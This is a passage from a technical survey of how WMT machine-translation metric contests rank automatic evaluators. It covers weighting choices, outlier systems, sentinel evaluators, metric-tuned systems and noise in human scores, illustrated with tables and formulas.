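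At WMT23, Freitag and colleagues cut the number of tasks to ten and averaged agreement scores instead of ranks. One task, pairwise accuracy on the systems of all three language pairs together, had a weight of 3. The other nine had a weight of 1 each and consisted of system-level Pearson's $r$, segment-level Pearson's $r$ and segment-level tie-calibrated accuracy for each language pair. System-level and segment-level tasks therefore each made up half of the total weight of 12.

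WMT has kept this even split while changing the statistics and the languages. The table gives the main ranking for each year.

| Year | Tasks | What WMT averaged | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 201 | Cluster ranks | Varied by task |
| 2023 | 10 | Agreement scores | 3 for pairwise accuracy, 1 for each of the others |
| 2024 | 6 (3 language pairs, 2 levels) | Agreement scores | Equal |
| 2025 | 28 (14 language pairs, 2 levels) | Agreement scores | Equal |
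| 2026 | 16 (8 language pairs, 2 levels) | Agreement scores | Equal |

Weighting every language pair equally is also a choice. Lavie and colleagues did this at WMT25, so English–Bhojpuri counted as much as English–Chinese. That suits a contest meant to encourage evaluators that work in many languages, but a company that translates mostly into Chinese would want different weights.

### Averaged ranks depend on who else entered

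A rank depends on the other entrants, so a new entrant can change the order of two evaluators whose own results stay the same. Suppose only TASER-Ref and YiSi-1 had entered WMT25. TASER-Ref has the higher system-level average (0.846 against 0.791) and YiSi-1 has the higher segment-level average (0.558 against 0.549). Each has one first place and one second place, so they tie.

If chrF (0.789 and 0.554) is also added, it ranks third on systems and second on segments. TASER-Ref drops to third on segments, so YiSi-1 wins with an average rank of 1.5 against 2. If TASER-No-Ref (0.833 and 0.499), a version of TASER that works without references, is added instead of chrF, it ranks second on systems and third on segments. YiSi-1 drops to third on systems, so TASER-Ref wins with an average rank of 1.5 against 2.

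If evaluators are ranked by averaging their ranks across tasks, a team could help its best evaluator by also submitting a weaker variant of it. WMT25 allowed each team one primary and two secondary submissions, so teams could have done this if the organisers had still averaged ranks.

Averaging cluster ranks also gives more influence to tasks where the significance tests separate the evaluators into more clusters, even if the nominal weights are equal. At WMT25, the evaluators formed 20 clusters at the system level and 38 at the segment level. GPT-4.1 is three ranks above YiSi-1 on systems, with a lead of 0.058, but 17 ranks below it on segments, where it trails by 0.069.

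Averaging the published cluster ranks would have made YiSi-1 the winner of WMT25, with an average of 2.5 (ranks 4 and 1). The official winner, TASER-Ref (1 and 5), would have tied for second with chrF (4 and 2) at 3, and GPT-4.1 would have averaged 9.5. WMT22 averaged the ranks from each separate task, so applying its exact rule to the 28 tasks of WMT25 might give a different result.

### Averaged scores favour the statistic with the wider spread

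An evaluator's average agreement score depends only on its own results, not on which other evaluators are included. But agreement scores from different tasks are not on a common scale. If evaluators' scores range from 0.50 to 0.90 on one task and from 0.68 to 0.69 on another, the first task almost entirely determines the ranking by average score.

One WMT24 task, on English–Spanish data, was of this second kind. DiIanni and Deutsch found that tie-calibrated accuracies on it differed by at most 0.009. As one of six equally weighted tasks, it could change an evaluator's overall average by no more than 0.0015, so it had practically no effect on the outcome.

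Rescaling also changes how much a task counts. At WMT23, the organisers converted each correlation to the 0-to-1 scale of accuracy before averaging:

$$r' = \frac{r+1}{2}$$

This conversion halves every difference between correlations, so an evaluator's lead of 0.10 on Pearson's $r$ counted only as much as a lead of 0.05 on accuracy.

One could instead divide the scores on each task by their standard deviation across evaluators, which would give every task the same spread. But the standard deviation depends on which evaluators entered, and a few very bad ones would increase it, so the task would have less influence on how the good ones are ranked. Dividing by it would also give full weight to tasks like English–Spanish in 2024, where most of the small differences between evaluators may be noise.

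Over all 45 evaluators at WMT25, the two levels have almost the same range, 0.383 on systems and 0.382 on segments. But among the ten evaluators with the highest overall averages, the range is 0.122 on systems and only 0.069 on segments. The system level therefore had more influence on the order near the top, even though the two levels had equal weights.

### Reweighting the WMT25 results

With a weight of $w$ on the system level, an evaluator's overall score is

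$$w \cdot \text{SPA} + (1-w) \cdot \text{acc}_{eq}$$

where $\text{acc}_{eq}$ is tie-calibrated accuracy. The next table gives this score for three values of $w$, with each evaluator's place among all 45 in brackets.

| Evaluator | Systems | Segments | $w = 1/3$ | $w = 1/2$ (official) | $w = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.648 (1) | 0.698 (1) | 0.747 (1) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.636 (2) | 0.674 (2) | 0.713 (5) |
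| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.632 (3) | 0.672 (3) | 0.711 (6) |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.626 (5) | 0.672 (3) | 0.718 (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.609 (9) | 0.669 (5) | 0.729 (2) |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.610 (8) | 0.666 (7) | 0.722 (3) |

GPT-4.1 moves from ninth to second place as $w$, the weight on system-level agreement, rises from one third to two thirds. It overtakes YiSi-1 when $w$ exceeds about 0.54, so moving from equal weights to $w = 0.55$ reverses their order, and nothing about translation evaluation makes 0.50 a better choice than 0.55.

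TASER-Ref's first place is much more secure. YiSi-1 would beat it only if the system level had less than about 14% of the weight, and GPT-4.1 only if that level had more than about 95%. A reader can do this calculation for any table that gives both levels, and it is a better guide to a winner's lead than the overall average alone. But it covers only the weights of the two levels, and changing the languages or the statistics could still produce another winner.

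### Language pairs and references

The WMT25 average also hides large differences between language pairs. Some of these come from the quality of the references used to help judge the machine translations. The human annotators scored the references too, so Lavie and colleagues could tell where the references were good. In five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, the reference was alone in the top cluster. In three others it was mediocre. For English–Chinese, it placed between 11th and 13th, behind many of the machine translations.

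Lavie and colleagues compared each evaluator's average system-level agreement in the two groups:

| Evaluator | Uses the reference | Change from good to poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | +0.178 |
| Command R7B | No | +0.201 |

YiSi-1 loses 0.133 more than GPT-4.1 between the two groups, which is over twice the gap between them in the overall system-level ranking (0.058). YiSi-1 might therefore have matched GPT-4.1 at the system level if the contest had used better references, and would have been much further behind if it had used worse ones.

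Reference quality can't be the whole explanation, since evaluators that don't use references should not gain 0.2 when the references get worse. The two groups also contain different languages and translation systems. The small language models may be better at judging Russian, Chinese and German than Estonian and Icelandic.

In the separate ranking for the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, GEMBA-v2 had the highest overall average (0.638) and shared rank 1 with TASER-Ref (0.633), which had been clearly ahead on the other 14 pairs. The changes were larger further down the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B rose 22 places, from 35th of 45 in the main ranking to 13th of 38 in this one, and the absence of seven reference-based evaluators accounts for only seven of those places.

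A ranking over two language pairs is fragile, and the Maasai and Italian pairs have little in common. According to Lavie and colleagues, annotators often marked entire Maasai segments as errors, whereas the errors in Italian were mostly short and isolated. An evaluator can do well on Maasai by recognising complete nonsense, but that helps little with Italian.

### A different task on the same data

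Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. For each evaluator and language pair, they chose the score threshold that gave the highest F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged translations that really were catastrophic, and $R$ is the share of catastrophic translations that the evaluator flagged.

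The ranking by average F1 over six language pairs differs greatly from the official one. Claude 4 came first, although it ranked only 31st on segments. chrF, second on segments, came 31st of 45, and UvA-MT, last on systems, came sixth. On Serbian, GPT-4.1 reached 74% and Claude 4 73%, while chrF reached only 17%.

Most pairs of translations in the official segment-level task contain no catastrophic errors, so an evaluator can miss them and still rank most pairs correctly. Someone who wants to prevent embarrassing failures may therefore find the official ranking close to useless.

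The ranking also depends on the languages. On Arabic, every evaluator scored between 76% and 84%, and even the sentinel that is given only the source text reached 76%. If a share $p$ of the translations is catastrophic, an evaluator that flags every translation has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. The sentinel probably got its 76% this way, which would mean that about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. Arabic raised every evaluator's average but did little to separate them, so the order depended mostly on Serbian and Bhojpuri.

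### Longer segments and fewer data points

WMT has used multi-sentence segments since 2025. They let annotators and evaluators take more context into account, but the same amount of text yields fewer scores. If each segment contains four sentences, a test set of 1,200 sentences per system becomes 300 segments. With 14 systems, the number of same-input pairs falls from 109,200 to 27,300.

The system averages can also lose precision. If an annotator's score is typically off by 20 points, whatever the length of the text, the average of 1,200 sentence scores is off by about 0.6 points and the average of 300 passage scores by about 1.2. The loss is smaller if annotators take more care over a long passage and so judge it more accurately than a sentence.

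Length also affects how many translations are tied. If a system translates 80% of sentences without error and errors are independent, it translates 41% of four-sentence passages without error. Two such systems will both be error-free on 64% of single sentences but on 17% of passages. Longer segments therefore mean fewer human ties, which changes what tie-calibrated accuracy rewards. This may be one reason human ties were much rarer at WMT25 than in the 2022 data, although the finer scale of ESA scores must also have contributed.

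When segments differ in length, the organisers also have to decide what to average over. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for translation systems. Kanojia and colleagues used several language models to produce candidate reference translations for WMT26, and human annotators scored these like any other system's output. Their average score over segments was 75.8, which placed them 13th of 44 systems. Averaging first within each document and then over documents lowered their score to 67.4 and their rank to 20th, but raised human post-editing of machine translations from eighth to second.

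Averaging over segments gives spoken text much less weight than averaging over documents, because a spoken document at WMT26 was a single segment, while a software document could have up to 37. In the sample used by Kanojia and colleagues, spoken text made up 19.8% of the segments but 66.1% of the documents. It was also the weakest domain, with an average score of 63.2 against 86.8 for software. They note that nothing in the released data indicates which average is official. Evaluators are tested on their agreement with the human ranking of systems, so changing the averaging method could raise one evaluator's agreement and lower another's even if the human scores stayed the same.

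Mixing domains can also hide agreement. Kanojia and colleagues correlated human scores of their translations with MetricX-24 scores. The correlation was −0.12 over all 2,272 documents but 0.27 within social media posts. They had used MetricX-24 to select these translations, which removed most of those it scored low and probably weakened every correlation. The gap still illustrates that the pooled result need not resemble the result for any one domain.

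### WMT26

The 2026 contest covered 21 language pairs, but the main ranking used eight, including Czech–German, English–Icelandic and English–Northern Sámi. The organisers asked teams that couldn't run their evaluators on everything to prioritise those eight (WMT, 2026). In July they replaced Czech–Ukrainian, which had no references, with Czech–Vietnamese. They also dropped English–Korean from the contest because they couldn't obtain human scores for it.

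*Hy-MT3* reprints part of the official results. The organisers gave equal weight to segment-level PDP and system-level SPA, and to every language pair, when averaging. They used a "screen-based" version of PDP, which presumably compares only translations that an annotator saw side by side.

| Evaluator | Segments: PDP | Systems: SPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
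| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The table in *Hy-MT3* leaves out many entrants. It has no compact open language model near the top, although Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' report as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

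Prompted language models now lead at both segment and system level, whereas most did badly at segment level a year earlier. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the models are newer. But the order of older evaluators changed too. BERTScore had a higher overall average than COMET-22 at WMT25 (0.662 against 0.624) but a much lower one at WMT26 (0.677 against 0.736). Both are fixed programs from before 2023, so the reversal must come from changes in the contest.

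The contest changed its segment-level statistic, most of its languages, its annotation protocol and its references all at once. WMT26 no longer had references that people translated from scratch. For some language pairs it used machine translations corrected by human editors, and for others it used machine translations prepared by Kanojia and colleagues. The latter varied in quality. On English–Indonesian, one of the eight main pairs, they scored 7.8 points below the average of six strong translation systems, but on English–Armenian they scored only 1.2 points below it. Poor references may have hurt chrF and BERTScore, but the published averages don't separate this from the effect of PDP.

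The new statistic also gives segments more influence on the overall order, since the evaluators in the table have a range of 0.310 on PDP and 0.200 on SPA. Gemini 3.6 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.001 and 0.004, but because it is ahead at both levels, no choice of weights would reverse their order.

Tencent's team reports that its own evaluator, TransRubric, which was not an official entry, does better than all of these. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it scores 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, averaging 0.832. That is 0.002 higher than the plain Gemini evaluator, but the lead depends on weighting segments and systems equally. If systems counted twice as much as segments, the two evaluators would tie exactly at 0.861.

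## Can an evaluator score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its judgment?

An evaluator can agree closely with human scores because the test was easy, or because a shortcut can raise the agreement statistic. It can agree poorly because developers have tuned some of the tested systems to score well on it. Researchers can't detect these causes from the agreement figure, so they have looked for them by changing the set of systems and by testing evaluators that lack the information needed to judge well.

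### Very weak systems

In 2019, WMT still used Pearson's $r$ for system-level evaluation, although it is sensitive to outlier systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recomputed that year's results without the outliers.

They first needed a rule for what counts as an outlier. The usual method is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which helps to hide it. Mathur and colleagues used medians instead. If $s$ stands for the systems' average human scores, then

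$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\left(|s - \text{median}(s)|\right), \qquad z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

and they discard every system whose $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. (MAD is the median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed.)

The invented five-system example near the start had human scores of 84, 82, 80, 78 and 46. The median is 80 and the MAD is 2.97, so the last system has a $z$ of −11.5 and is clearly an outlier. If $z$ is calculated from the mean and standard deviation instead, it is only −1.8. No system in a group of five can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the usual method with a cut-off of 2.5 would never find an outlier in a group that size.

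Mathur and colleagues apply the rule only to the human scores. If humans find a system ordinary and the evaluator gives it a terrible score, that system is also an outlier, but the score is the evaluator's mistake and should count.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained outliers. The table gives Pearson's $r$ for three of them, before and after removal.

| Evaluator | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 | Without 2 | Gujarati–English, all 11 | Without 1 |
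|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

YiSi-2 is a variant of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference. On English–German, its correlation of 0.92 with human scores came entirely from two very weak systems. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no relation to the human ones. The two weak systems also made BLEU look nearly as good as YiSi-1. BLEU's correlation was 0.02 lower than YiSi-1's with them included and 0.11 lower without them.

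On Gujarati–English, removing the outlier instead raised most evaluators' correlations, because they had scored it too high. The higher correlations hide the fact that these evaluators failed to recognise a very bad system, which is a serious problem. Mathur and colleagues therefore think it is not ideal to report only the correlation without outliers. They also recommend plotting the evaluator's scores against the human ones, because very different patterns of error can produce the same $r$.

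Removing outlier systems also leaves even fewer systems to compare, as when French–German went from ten to seven. With so few systems, $r$ becomes erratic. On German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with the human scores over the systems ranked second to fifth, but at −1 over the top four. The WMT organisers had worried that evaluators seemed to fail on the best systems in some language pairs. Mathur and colleagues found the same kind of swings among weaker systems of similar quality, so part of that apparent failure may have been noise.

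Pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2021, limits the effect of outlier systems without removing them. With 22 systems, only 41 of the 231 pairs include one of the two outliers. An evaluator that gets those 41 pairs right and guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing on every pair. But the easy pairs still raise every evaluator's score a little.

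### Small gaps

Outliers are only the extreme case of systems that are easy to tell apart. People mostly need help comparing systems of similar quality.

Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human judgments for 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest. When two systems' BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than three points, humans saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When the scores differed by three to five points, humans saw none in about a quarter. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two BLEU points, and Mathur and colleagues concluded that such gains were real improvements only about half the time. When the BLEU difference was not significant, humans still clearly preferred one system in half of the pairs.

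chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM made fewer such errors, but over half of the errors that any one evaluator made were shared by all the others tested. Checking a BLEU gain with a second evaluator is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Some of these "errors" may also come from the human side. Each system typically had 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings, which by Wei and Jia's calculation is too few to detect a difference of one point out of 100.

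Lavie and colleagues did a similar analysis for WMT25, pooling the 14 language pairs with references. For each evaluator, they estimated how large a gap between two systems gives an 80% chance that the human scores differ significantly. They also estimated the gap that gives an 80% chance of significance in a test on the evaluator's own scores.

| Evaluator | Gap for its own significance | Gap for human significance |
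|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| TASER-Ref | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The scales differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other. But in every row the second gap is more than three times the first, even for GPT-4.1, which ranked first at the system level. Lavie and colleagues stress that these thresholds are meant to give a rough sense of the scores and don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

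Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, proposed computing Kendall's $\tau$ only over pairs of summarization systems whose evaluator scores differ by no more than a chosen margin. To choose a realistic margin, they surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported gain on a standard set of news articles was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points.

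They used the news summaries of Fabbri and colleagues (SummEval) and of Bhandari and colleagues (REALSumm). ROUGE-1 had a $\tau$ of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm over all pairs, but only 0.08 and 0.0 over pairs within 0.5 points of each other. So for the typical published improvement, ROUGE was hardly better than chance at identifying which system people preferred. BERTScore did better, but its $\tau$ on SummEval also dropped, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

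These estimates are very uncertain. SummEval has 120 pairs of systems, and about a fifth of them are within 0.5 ROUGE points of each other. A $\tau$ of 0.08 over 24 pairs means the metric ranked 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.4. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there are few pairs and add that the human judgments may not be precise enough to rank such similar systems.

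The noise-and-bias model predicts a lower $\tau$ on close pairs for any imperfect evaluator, including the chatbot judges, so the lower $\tau$ is not specific to ROUGE. The more useful finding is how large the gap between two systems must be before their ordering is reliable, and that published gains in summarization were often smaller.

The restriction also gives each evaluator its own set of pairs, because two systems can be close on ROUGE and far apart on BERTScore. This suits someone who has a ROUGE difference of 0.5 and wants to know how well it predicts human judgments. For ranking evaluators, selecting pairs by human scores is fairer, as Gao, Liu and colleagues did with the chatbot ratings, because every evaluator is then tested on the same pairs.

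Deutsch and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new evaluator report the correlation at several margins as well as the usual one. They also suggest spending human effort on direct comparisons between similar systems, instead of scoring a wide range of systems separately. Finally, they propose using the evaluator to score systems on the whole test set, even if humans have judged only a small part of it. In their data, scoring 11,490 articles instead of 100 narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm.

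### Guessing which inputs are hard

An evaluator can also raise its correlation with human scores by predicting them from the wrong information. Perrella and colleagues built the sentinel evaluators to detect this. Each is a neural network trained on past human scores, but it reads only the source text, only the translation or only the reference. The source-only sentinel is not given the translation it scores, so an evaluator can match its agreement with human scores without judging translations.

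It can achieve quite a lot if the statistic pools translations of all inputs together. If a share $h$ of the variance in the human scores lies between inputs, an evaluator that predicted each input's average score perfectly would have a pooled Pearson correlation of

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{h}$$

With 30% of the variance between inputs, that is 0.55. Grouping by system leaves this shortcut open, and grouping by input closes it.

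On the English–German data of WMT24, DiIanni and Deutsch got these results for the two sentinels that don't read the translation, with ranks among 26 evaluators:

| Sentinel | Pearson, pooled | Pearson, by input | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| Reference only | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

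An evaluator that was given no translations ranked 13th under pooling, ahead of half the evaluators, but it tied for last with the reference-only sentinel under the other three statistics.

The sentinels show that the shortcut exists, but not how much real evaluators use it. Gao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ranked 31 evaluators on the Chinese–English data of WMT22 under all three groupings. The 31 include two sizes of MetricX, each with one version trained on DA scores and another on MQM scores.

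| Evaluator | By input | Pooled | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XL, trained on DA | 0.412 (1) | 0.468 (8) | 0.442 (9) |
| MetricX XXL, trained on DA | 0.402 (2) | 0.464 (10) | 0.439 (10) |
| MetricX XL, trained on MQM | 0.382 (5) | 0.575 (3) | 0.556 (3) |
| MetricX XXL, trained on MQM | 0.381 (6) | 0.581 (2) | 0.566 (1) |
| MaTESe | 0.269 (18) | 0.528 (5) | 0.507 (5) |

At both sizes, the DA version is better when translations are compared only with others of the same input, and the MQM version is clearly better when translations are pooled or grouped by system. One possible reason is length. The human scores in this test are MQM scores, which tend to be lower for longer texts because they have more room for errors. A network trained on MQM scores can use this pattern to predict which inputs will score low, but the pattern doesn't help it rank translations of the same input. The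 MQM versions may also have learned legitimate things about the MQM scale, such as how much a major error lowers the score, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Perrella and colleagues recommended grouping by input, and Lavie and colleagues followed that advice at WMT25. A publisher that flags bad output may not mind the shortcut, as long as the low scores are correct.

### Judging only the translation

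Grouping by input does little to lower the score of the translation-only sentinel, because it can still compare the fluency of two translations of the same text. Clumsy translations are often inaccurate too. The table compares the WMT25 results of two sentinels and two evaluators that read both the source and the translation.

| Evaluator | Reads | Systems: SPA | Rank | Segments: tie-calibrated accuracy | Rank |
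|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | Source | 0.509 | 19 | 0.193 | 37 |
| Translation-only sentinel | Translation | 0.572 | 16 | 0.494 | 17 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Both | 0.526 | 18 | 0.484 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |

The source-only sentinel gives every system the same average, so its system-level score of 0.509 is about what guessing would produce and is a useful baseline for the other figures. COMETKiwi-22, which was trained on years of human scores, scored barely higher.

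On segments, the translation-only sentinel scored higher than 26 of the other 44 evaluators, including all 12 language models that the organisers prompted as judges. Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels rank low throughout, as they should, but this is true only of the source-only sentinel and of both sentinels at the system level. Either the 26 evaluators are worse than one that ignores the source, or the statistic undervalues them. The second explanation is probably part of the reason, because the sentinel's continuous scores suit tie-calibrated accuracy better than round numbers do.

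Not every success of this sentinel indicates a flaw in the test, because some failures are visible in the translation alone. In English–Bhojpuri, systems often produced a mixture of languages, and the sentinel detected catastrophic translations better than GPT-4.1 did (an F1 of 54% against 39%). A reader of the output would notice such failures too, so an evaluator deserves credit for catching them.

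A more direct test is to give evaluators fluent translations that have the wrong meaning. WMT collects such examples in challenge sets, which research teams build to expose particular weaknesses. The 2025 sets showed that evaluators are still susceptible to fluent but irrelevant text. Under WMT's 2026 rules, however, challenge sets don't count towards the official results. The baselines planned for that year also included no sentinels, although a translation-only sentinel would have been a useful check on the new segment-level statistic.

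### Systems tuned to please an evaluator

Developers use evaluators to improve their translation systems as well as to measure them. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a system generates many candidate translations and outputs the one that an evaluator without references scores highest. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a reference-based evaluator such as COMET scores each candidate using the others as references, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average score. Developers can also use an evaluator's scores as the reward during training.

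All of these methods pick translations that the evaluator scores highly, and some of those scores are too high because of the evaluator's errors. Suppose a system writes 16 candidates per sentence. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 10. The candidate with the highest score will, on average, score about 19.7 points above a typical one. Only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from quality (25 out of 125), so only a fifth of the gain, or 3.9 points, is real, and the other 15.8 points are error.

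Those errors were random before the selection, but now nearly every output of this system has an error in its favour, so the evaluator is biased towards the system. Other evaluators share this bias to the extent that they make the same mistakes. If a second evaluator's errors are equally large and correlate at 0.5 with those of the first, it overrates the chosen translations by 7.9 points.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranks the entrants in WMT25's translation contest by automatic scores. It warns that this ranking may favour systems that use re-ranking and that the human ranking will replace it. Automatic scores also helped decide which systems the annotators would see, so systems tuned to those scores were more likely to enter the data on which WMT then tested the evaluators.

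Lavie and colleagues checked how much this mattered by recomputing system-level agreement using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to an evaluator. These were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Evaluator | SPA, all systems | SPA, selected systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
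| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 | −0.090 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.374 | −0.091 |

COMET-22 rose from well below BLEU to level with it, and the gap between COMET-22 and GPT-4.1 halved, from 0.140 to 0.070. Lavie and colleagues had expected gains for the evaluators that developers were likely to tune their systems for, and many of the biggest gains were among evaluators related to COMET. String-matching evaluators, which few developers still tune for, hardly changed. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system using an evaluator that had any role in training it.

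The translation-only sentinel has the largest gain in the analysis, although hardly anyone would tune a system to score well on it. It was trained on much the same human scores as COMET-22 and starts from the same language model, so the two probably share many errors. If so, the tuned systems had learned to produce text with surface features that COMET-like networks overrate, regardless of what the text means.

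But removing the tuned systems also left a smaller set with a different mix of systems, which may be easier or harder to rank. Tuning can't easily explain why Command R7B and UvA-MT lost 0.09. It also can't easily explain why COMETKiwi-22, an obvious choice for re-ranking because it works without references, gained less than half as much as COMET-22. Removing the same number of untuned systems at random would show how much agreement changes for other reasons, but Lavie and colleagues don't report such a control.

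GPT-4.1's stability in 2025 may only mean that few developers had tuned their systems to language-model judges by then. More are now doing so. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) compared several language models as judges of candidate translations and chose Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge for its final submission. A newer version, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was the best official evaluator in that year's contest.

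Tencent's team built TransRubric partly to guide the development of its own models, and also used it as the main measure of their quality. On the WMT26 translation test, *Hy-MT3* reports a TransRubric score of 85.6 for the team's largest model, four points above its rival Index-Translate-35B. GEMBA, running on a different language model, scores the Tencent model half a point below that rival. Tuning the model to TransRubric would produce this pattern, but the two evaluators may simply weigh errors differently.

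### Do tuned systems belong in the test?

The best argument for keeping the tuned systems is that users will encounter them. Someone who compares published translation systems with COMET-22 usually doesn't know which of them used COMET in training or decoding. For that person, 0.709 is a more realistic figure than 0.770. Resistance to tuning is also a useful property in an evaluator, and a test without tuned systems can't measure it.

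The loss from including tuned systems depends on how popular an evaluator is with developers. If a team trained a copy of COMET-22 with different random errors and kept it private, the copy would score higher than the original, at least until others began to use it. An evaluator can also fall in the ranking from one year to the next without judging ordinary translations any worse. The figure that includes tuned systems is therefore a poor measure of judgment, even if it predicts performance in the current contest well.

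Publishing both figures, as Lavie and colleagues did, seems better than choosing one. A developer comparing two untuned versions of a model can use the figure that excludes tuned systems, and a reader of published results can use the figure for all systems. Both figures would be easier to interpret if entrants had to declare which evaluators they had used and how, so that the organisers didn't need to guess.

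Neither figure is enough for a developer who wants to tune a system to an evaluator. The evaluator's errors on ordinary translations then matter less than its errors on the translations that tuning produces. Measuring those errors would require tuning the same system to each candidate evaluator separately and having people score the results.

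## How reliable are the human judgments themselves?

Two professional translators who score the same translation out of 100 often disagree by 15 to 20 points. Zouhar and colleagues had two sets of annotators score every translation in their English–Japanese test of contrastive ESA. When annotators saw one translation at a time, the two scores differed by 20.0 points on average. Even when the same annotator scored a translation twice, the scores differed by 9.7 points on average. Some of the disagreement between automatic evaluators and humans must therefore come from inconsistency in the human scores.

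### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose that a human score is the true quality plus a random error, and that this error is unrelated to the quality and to the evaluator's own mistakes. The reliability $R$ of the human scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality and $\sigma_h$ the spread of the human errors. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how such errors weaken, or attenuate, a correlation:

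$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the evaluator's correlation with error-free human scores. (Spearman's full formula has a second factor for errors in the other variable, but an evaluator's noise is its own fault and belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$.) Even a perfect evaluator would only reach $\sqrt{R}$.

The table applies the formula to an evaluator with a true correlation of 0.60 in every row. The quality spreads are invented, but the human error of 15 points is realistic, since two annotators would differ by about 17 points on average if their errors were normally distributed.

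| Comparison | Quality spread | Human error | $R$ | Perfect evaluator | This evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, one annotator | 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Single outputs, mean of three annotators | 15 | 8.7 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Outputs for the same input, one annotator | 8 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Systems, mean of 300 outputs | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

As in the noise-and-bias model, human noise costs far more on single outputs than on systems. It costs most with grouping by input, because translations of the same text differ less in quality. (The third row is somewhat too pessimistic if one annotator scores all the translations of a text, since that annotator's general strictness then cancels out.)

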